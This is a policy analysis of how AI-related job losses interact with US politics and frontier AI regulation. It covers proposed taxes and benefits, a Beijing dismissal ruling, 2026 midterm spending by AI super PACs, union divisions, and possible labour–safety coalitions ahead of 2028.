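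Kelly's tax on excess profits might raise little from the frontier companies at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). The advertising tax would fall on older technology businesses instead. Ramzanali also makes a fiscal case for taxing AI that doesn't depend on public anger: about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so replacing wages with profits would shrink the tax base just as more people needed help.

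Taxes on employers target displacement more directly. Ramzanali lists a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. A general layoff tax would not require proof that AI caused each dismissal. But it would make hiring riskier, since an employer might later have to pay to let the new person go. That is a serious drawback when the main problem is reduced hiring of young people.

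Retraining subsidies could speed up the use of AI. The Gottheimer–Lawler credit covers training in machine learning and in writing AI prompts, so it would make adopting AI cheaper for employers. Trained employees may keep their jobs, but employers could still need fewer of them.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would suit many exposed professionals, but neither Roll Call nor Osmonbekov mentions it when describing the main bills. If a scheme covered half the loss, an analyst whose salary fell from $100,000 to $80,000 would receive $10,000 a year. It would not help new graduates, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

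### A Chinese ruling on dismissals

China has used employment law to put some of the cost of displacement on employers. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes a case that the Beijing labour authorities publicised in December 2025. A technology company had dismissed an employee after AI took over the job, arguing that circumstances had materially changed since the two sides signed the contract. The arbitrator ruled the dismissal unlawful because a material change had to be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a change in policy, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay ¥791,815, or about $114,000. The authorities added that employers should first try to change the contract, retrain the worker or offer another position.

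A Beijing lawyer expected the case to influence arbitration elsewhere, especially in northern China, but it may not deter many employers. Few workers pursue a claim because they fear that an arbitration record will hurt their job prospects. Companies can also wait for people to leave, use short-term contracts or hire through agencies. If employers did obey the ruling strictly, it would protect people who already have jobs but might make companies more reluctant to hire young applicants. The ruling also doesn't restrict what AI developers may build.

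### What would change frontier models

Most labour measures affect frontier developers only through their customers. Layoff notices, longer benefits and compensation awards don't change how developers train or test models. A heavy tax or a ban on using AI for certain work would reduce sales, which could leave developers with less money for new models, but no measure enacted by late 2026 was close to that scale. The limits on data centres had more potential to slow AI, but people mostly supported them for reasons other than jobs.

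Sanders's plan is the main exception. A government that held half the voting shares of a frontier developer could insist on more testing or veto a release. It could also push for less testing and a faster release, because delaying a profitable model would cost the public money. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support health care, education and housing.

Even the frontier safety laws, which apply directly to developers, leave most technical decisions to the companies. SB 53 sets no standard that a model must meet. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that an auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. A company could follow a poor framework and still release a dangerous model.

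Newer federal proposals would go further. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and Obernolte introduced in the summer, so that independent evaluators can work inside the largest developers and the government can order those developers to fix or pause a model. She also uses job loss to argue for legislation, saying that voters want to know whether their jobs will still exist in five years. However, the power to pause a model depends on catastrophic risk, so a forecast of mass unemployment would not trigger it.

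So far, labour measures do not seem to have crowded out these proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one Democrat released a draft on suing AI developers on the same day another presented a framework for catastrophic risks. Both kinds of bill multiplied during 2026. They will compete more directly when congressional leaders have time to pass only one of them.

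### Money for safety work

Spending on safety could move separately from regulation. A government might give its testing institute more staff without passing new rules, or pass strict rules without hiring enough staff to enforce them. Funding for public institutes, research grants and companies' own safety work also responds to different pressures.

The bills suggest how concern about jobs might affect public institutes. The Great American AI Act would write the federal testing centre, CAISI, into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The same draft includes job provisions, so a legislator who wanted them would also have to vote for the centre. In California, unions will help plan the public computing cluster, which could support safety research, but the work will go ahead only if the legislature funds it. Neither case shows that concern about jobs has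 changed a budget.

Kelly's fund seems unlikely to crowd out safety work through cost alone. It would begin with $30 billion, and a testing institute that cost, say, $100 million a year would need a third of 1% of that. Legislators could easily afford both, and the fund's stated purposes include reducing harms from the adoption of AI. But the programmes Roll Call lists are for paid training, small businesses and unemployment benefits. Safety researchers would have to compete for a share with unions, colleges and states, which have much larger constituencies.

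Safety laws impose the clearest new obligation on companies. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual audit, whatever happens to employment. Taxes to help displaced workers might reduce safety spending if developers treated safety research as an easy place to save, but developers might equally cut marketing or accept lower profits. To show that jobs politics had changed safety spending, researchers would need budgets from before and after a specific event, such as a campaign over layoffs or a new tax, and a way to separate out the effect of safety incidents in the same period.

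### Whether job-driven rules would miss severe risks

Rules written in response to job losses may be poorly targeted at severe risks. A cheap, older model can displace thousands of clerks without being able to help anyone make a weapon, while the most dangerous model might displace nobody because its developer has not released it. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and layoff notices would not reveal those risks. A government can also extend benefits after it has counted lost jobs, but it needs to act before a catastrophe happens.

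Any serious regulation of AI arguably builds the state's general capacity to oversee it. Officials learn how the companies work, gain legal powers to demand information, and hire people who understand it. A token tax, for example, would require the government to measure how much AI each large company sells. Safety regulators could use the same records to see which models are spreading fastest.

China offers a partial precedent, because a complaint about working conditions there contributed to technical oversight of the software involved. Stephen G. recounts that a 2020 magazine investigation caused public anger over the treatment of delivery drivers, whose apps set such tight time limits that the drivers broke traffic rules to meet them. In 2021, the government told the platforms to loosen those limits. A broader regulation on recommendation algorithms also made companies file detailed disclosures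 about how their systems worked.

That precedent supports the argument about legal powers more than the one about expertise. Officials who can judge whether a delivery schedule is fair cannot necessarily tell whether a model could help to design a virus. California also splits the work between agencies, with layoff notices going to its employment department and reports of critical AI incidents going to its emergency services office. Unless a law lets such agencies share staff or data, what one learns may not help the other much. A jobs backlash would help AI safety regulation most if it led to an agency with broad authority over AI developers, and least if it only added a reporting requirement for employers.

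## The coalitions around frontier AI

Only Congress could create an agency with broad authority over AI developers, and the groups that could form a majority for such an agency want different things. Democrats represent most of the places where AI threatens office jobs, while Republicans have promoted the companies that build it. Unions are divided over AI, and so are AI companies. Heavy job losses in a few cities would put pressure on all these groups, but not always towards stricter rules.

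### Leicht's forecast

Soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Leicht described four forces he expected to shape the parties' positions on AI and jobs. He concluded that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to turn against AI.

**Democrats can gain from opposing AI.** The party's economic populists already campaign against large corporations and for job security, so opposing AI fits their message. Opposing it also helps them answer Republicans who claim to defend manual workers against city elites. The administration has aligned itself so publicly with technology executives that Democrats can accuse it of betraying workers.

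Many on the right also dislike coastal billionaires, but attacking AI would divide the Republican Party's populists from its technology donors. Leicht thinks being in office is the bigger obstacle. A party that has celebrated data centres would find it hard to campaign against AI, just as a party that governs during high inflation gains little by complaining about prices.

**Democratic voters are more exposed to job losses.** AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff, so the losses would fall mainly on young people in cities. Republicans could treat these losses as other people's problem, and some of their voters might enjoy seeing coastal professionals lose their jobs. Democrats would face demands for action but have few effective policies to offer. Leicht is unsure how much this matters, because anxiety about job loss usually affects politics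 more than job loss itself does, and anxiety may not closely match exposure.

**Republicans can promise construction work.** The Action Plan hinted at a trade in which the country loses some office jobs but gains manual jobs building AI infrastructure. Leicht doesn't know whether this would work as policy, but he thinks it could work as a message even if it created few jobs, because building sites provide headlines and campaign events. The governing party could say that AI is changing the economy rather than draining it. The gains would go to manual workers in Republican states, and the message would fit the case for tariffs, which also treats manufacturing jobs as especially valuable.

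Leicht therefore thinks safety advocates would be mistaken to count on job losses to produce support for strong AI regulation. Politicians can respond to job losses in other ways, and Republicans have good reason to stop voters from concluding that protecting jobs requires regulating AI. But he sees two openings. Republicans need policies that move displaced workers into new jobs, and anyone who wants to influence the Democrats' position could start early with labour groups and representatives of exposed districts.

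### The 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking more than two dozen House districts and at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Franzen lists seven Senate winners: Josh Turek in Iowa, Adam Hamilton in Kansas, Troy Jackson in Maine, Roy Cooper in North Carolina, Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Annie Andrews in South Carolina and James Talarico in Texas. Hamilton's win was the party's first in a Kansas Senate race since 1932. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa.

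AI companies and their allies spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats through super PACs, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for each party.

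The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, one of the places most exposed to AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier models, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a defeat for Public First. But the result doesn't show that Manhattan's Democrats rejected AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

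The networks then spent much less on close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Another explanation is that super PACs often spend modest sums supporting candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and improves the PAC's record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

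White also published a race-by-race account the morning after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). These are the competitive races in it that involved AI money:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
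| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
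| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |

(Stan gives $4.8 million for South Carolina.)

The Republican lost eight of these nine races, whether AI groups had supported the candidate, opposed them or done both, so party explains the results better than AI money does. By White's count, the side that crypto and AI groups backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, but a bad year for Republicans would produce about the same result. If each Republican in a close race had a 75% chance of losing, a group that backed 12 of them would expect nine to lose, whatever voters thought of AI.

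The advertising makes the results even harder to interpret. Curi (2026) writes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the television and digital advertisements from Leading the Future and Public First mostly avoided mentioning AI, so a voter who saw one and voted the other way was not necessarily rejecting the industry's position.

Some Democrats campaigned on AI directly. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Michigan, El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. He proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can hold these positions and win a swing state, which other politicians will notice. But Democrats already held the seat, and candidates who said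 much less about AI also won that night.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, planned a $4 million advertising campaign in four competitive House districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that the advertisements attacked Republican incumbents for a 2025 vote to block state AI laws. They were about who should regulate AI, not about lost jobs. In polls the group commissioned in those districts, voters trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Even winning all four seats would have been weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because many other House seats changed hands. The group could learn more by showing an AI advertisement in randomly chosen towns and comparing the votes there with those in other towns.

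In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. That may be true in some close races, since over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor. But only 1% of respondents in Cygnal's post-election poll said AI drove their vote, and none of these results isolates AI's effect. There is even less evidence that job losses from AI decided any race.

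### What regional losses would change for the parties

Leicht's forecast has held up reasonably well. More Democrats than Republicans campaigned against the AI industry, and Republicans struggled to distance themselves from it. Brockman personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, and attended one of its dinners with the president in October 2026. Some Republicans have broken with Trump's position anyway. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) names Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, as the most prominent.

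The construction message has done less well. Leicht expected data centres to give Republicans something popular to point to, but voters rejected nearly every data-centre proposal on local ballots in November. In South Carolina, Democrats used the association with data centres as an insult. The message may still appeal to construction workers, but many of their neighbours object to data centres being built.

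Concentrated job losses could make campaigning on data-centre jobs more useful to Republicans nationally and less useful in swing states. Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 office jobs in a large city, while a data centre 200 miles away employs 1,500 builders for two years and 100 people after that. If the city is San Francisco and the data centre is in North Dakota, the two groups vote in different states, and a Republican can campaign on the new jobs without facing the people who lost theirs. If the city is Phoenix and the data centre is in rural Arizona, both groups vote in Arizona's Senate and presidential elections, and the people who lost work greatly outnumber the builders.

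Job losses in Seattle, San Francisco or Manhattan would put most of the pressure on Democrats. Bove points out that voters there already support the party, so Democrats could lose their trust if its response disappoints them. Not everyone in these cities would want the same response. A representative from Seattle might hear from laid-off programmers who want limits on AI, Microsoft employees whose pay depends on selling it, and city officials who need the tax revenue.

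A regional slump could therefore widen the divide between the parties without producing a law. Democrats would have more reason to act, but Republicans from unaffected states would have little reason to join them. A bill would need 60 votes in the Senate under its usual rules, and the president's signature. Losses spread across the country, including Republican districts, would probably create a broader majority, even if no city suffered as badly.

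### The AI companies

AI companies are divided over frontier safety rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the groups linked to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm as trying to block state AI laws and punish the politicians who promote them. Anthropic has supported such laws and given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic has also fought the Pentagon over restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so a company that wants more regulation can still be in conflict with the government.

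A backlash over jobs would make this disagreement less useful to Anthropic. Its support for testing and incident reports sets it apart from its rivals when people worry about catastrophes, but not in the eyes of an accountant who has lost work to Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push unemployment up to 20%. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also predicted for years that whole classes of jobs would disappear, although he softened this slightly in May 2026, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Politicians could quote either executive against the whole industry.

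Companies that disagree about safety rules might therefore cooperate on jobs, most obviously by supporting compensation for displaced workers, as export-minded members of Congress did when trade eliminated jobs. Compensating regional losses would be relatively cheap. Paying $30,000 to each of 100,000 displaced workers would cost $3 billion, a tenth of the $30 billion that Senator Kelly's proposed fund would start with. A company could support such payments while still opposing limits on its models.

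More campaign spending looks less promising. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the election cycle with just over $20 million. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the spending can affect legislation without winning elections. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide that sponsoring an AI bill is not worth the risk, and there would be no way to count the bills that were never written for this reason.

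### Divided unions

Unions are the most obvious organisers of a backlash over jobs, but some of their members earn a living from AI's expansion. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a growing conflict within the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The construction unions, which are among its biggest members, strongly support data centres. Levy's *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (May 2026) reports that in some places they have joined technology companies against local opponents of the projects.

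Other union leaders have taken the opposite position. In April, the heads of many of the largest unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs" and demand that workers control how AI spreads (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026)). Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, has called AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to a Swedish analysis (Arbetsvärlden, *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026)). Leaders who cooperate with AI companies have also met resistance from their own members (Arria, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026)).

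Regional job losses could deepen this split, because the gains and losses would be in different places. A construction union might have a record number of members working on rural data centres while an office workers' union was losing members in a city. The AFL-CIO would have to represent both. It would probably find it easier to support better unemployment benefits, which would not hurt builders, than a halt to construction.

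Many of the most exposed workers are hard for unions to mobilise because few American programmers or financial analysts belong to one. Government clerks are more likely to be members, and their jobs are most concentrated in college towns and state capitals, where a union could pressure the legislature directly. Organised labour may therefore respond more strongly to job losses in Springfield, Illinois, than to larger losses in San Jose.

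### A possible alliance of labour and safety groups

Labour and AI safety groups both want legal limits on AI companies, and each has something the other needs. Unions have members in every state and experience winning votes. Safety groups understand the technology and have already helped write laws on frontier models. They supported California's SB 53 together, though it would probably have passed anyway.

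They could agree on some proposals more easily than others:

| Proposal | What labour could gain | What safety groups could gain | Where they may disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information about layoffs and hiring | Reports of tests, incidents and near misses | Very little, since one law could require both |
| Liability | Compensation when a faulty system wrongly dismisses or underpays someone | A financial reason for developers to prevent serious harm | Whether an ordinary layoff counts as harm |
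| Slower deployment | Time for retraining and better benefits | Time to test models | When the delay should end |
| Limits on training | Little direct protection for jobs | Fewer dangerous models | Construction unions could lose work |
| Sharing the gains | Higher pay, benefits or public ownership | Perhaps some money for research | Whether public income should depend on AI's growth |

Slower deployment looks like the most natural shared demand, but the two groups would want to lift the restrictions at different times. Wilkins recounts in *Injury to One* that Sanders has called for a pause on AI development until there are safety nets for displaced workers. Congress could meet that condition by passing generous unemployment benefits, even if the newest model could help someone build a weapon. A safety group might instead want a pause until a model passes certain tests, but passing them would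 not protect a clerk whose job the model could do safely.

Limits on training would be the hardest to agree on. A strict cap on developers' computing power would reduce the need for new data centres, leaving less work for members of construction unions. The benefits for unions that represent office workers are uncertain because employers could keep automating with existing models. Labour's own policy work concentrates on the workplace. The main aim of the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* is to give workers more power to bargain over how employers use AI. The paper is part of a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute that began with unemployment insurance.

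Sharing the gains could even lead labour to oppose slower development. If taxes on AI companies paid for unemployment benefits, a pause that reduced their revenue would also reduce the money for displaced workers.

Some groups already combine the two causes. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, supported El-Sayed in Michigan and spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, says in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* that warnings about rogue AI agents wiping out humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". Her union also supports Kelly's bill on taxes and unemployment benefits, so it has adopted the safety argument without giving up the economic one.

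Partisanship could make other alliances harder. Public First, which supports candidates from both parties, helped the Republicans Marques and Ricketts in their 2026 primaries. Many unions work mainly to elect Democrats and may distrust a network that helps their opponents, especially one that has taken money from an AI company. But a safety group that worked only with Democrats would have trouble getting laws passed while a Republican was president.

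The construction unions might still be won over. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition to data centres has strengthened these unions' bargaining position. AI companies need allies in these disputes, so the unions could demand commitments on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits in return for their support. Such a bargain is more realistic than asking builders to oppose their own work. However, a union that bargains with a developer is likely to put wages and guaranteed hours ahead of testing the models the data centre will run.

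Labour and safety groups could probably ally more easily on particular bills than on a single programme. A bill could combine layoff reporting with incident reporting, or unemployment benefits with money for government testing, so that each side has a reason to support it. A severe regional slump would give labour more influence over such a bill. Safety groups would then need to protect their provisions in the final negotiations, when legislators under pressure to help laid-off workers might drop whatever was delaying the vote.

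### Positions for 2028

Vice President JD Vance, a leading potential Republican candidate, has made the fullest case for his party's approach. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports his view that AI could be a new Industrial Revolution that makes workers more productive, raises wages and creates industries, provided that regulators do not get in the way and China does not win the race. Vance also argues that large AI companies welcome complicated rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". This argument lets a Republican both oppose regulation and distrust Silicon Valley, which partly answers Leicht's point about the party's divisions.

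Other conservatives disagree about AI. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Lowe Doescher (2026) worries more that AI will be too weak than that it will be dangerous, and criticises Democrats for following the industry leaders who asked for a slowdown. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in *The American Conservative*, Nicastro (2026) considers a political response to AI increasingly urgent. A primary between Vance and DeSantis could make this disagreement a campaign issue.

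Vance has also said that AI "will never replace human beings", the part of the Republican case most vulnerable to regional job losses. Phoenix could lose thousands of office jobs even while national employment kept growing, and ads filmed there would be enough for a Democratic campaign to attack his claim.

Democrats argue that rules would make AI safer, more accountable and more widely beneficial. Trahan argues that California's frontier law has not driven away the leading companies, so the United States can adopt safeguards without losing its lead over China. That law is new and fairly modest, so its record is weak evidence of what stricter rules would do. Senator Mark Kelly emphasizes the economy more, writing in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that if there is a race, its finish line must be economic opportunity for all Americans. Governors Gavin Newsom and JB Pritzker have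 both made AI safety more prominent, and Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September while Congress was deadlocked (Curi, 2026, *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*).

Democrats have yet to choose between these approaches. Tomorrow Together is spending an initial $1.1 million on research into how the party should talk about AI. Events could also move the debate away from jobs and safety. In *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, Beeton (2026) expects national security to matter more after reports that the Trump administration had worked to transfer advanced Nvidia chips to suppliers of the Chinese military.

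The timing of any job losses may matter as much as the parties' arguments. If the losses come before November 2028, Democrats can blame a Republican president who promoted AI, although Democrats will have controlled Congress for nearly two years. If the losses come after a Democratic victory, the new president will have to defend the economy, and Republicans can campaign against AI without attacking their own government.
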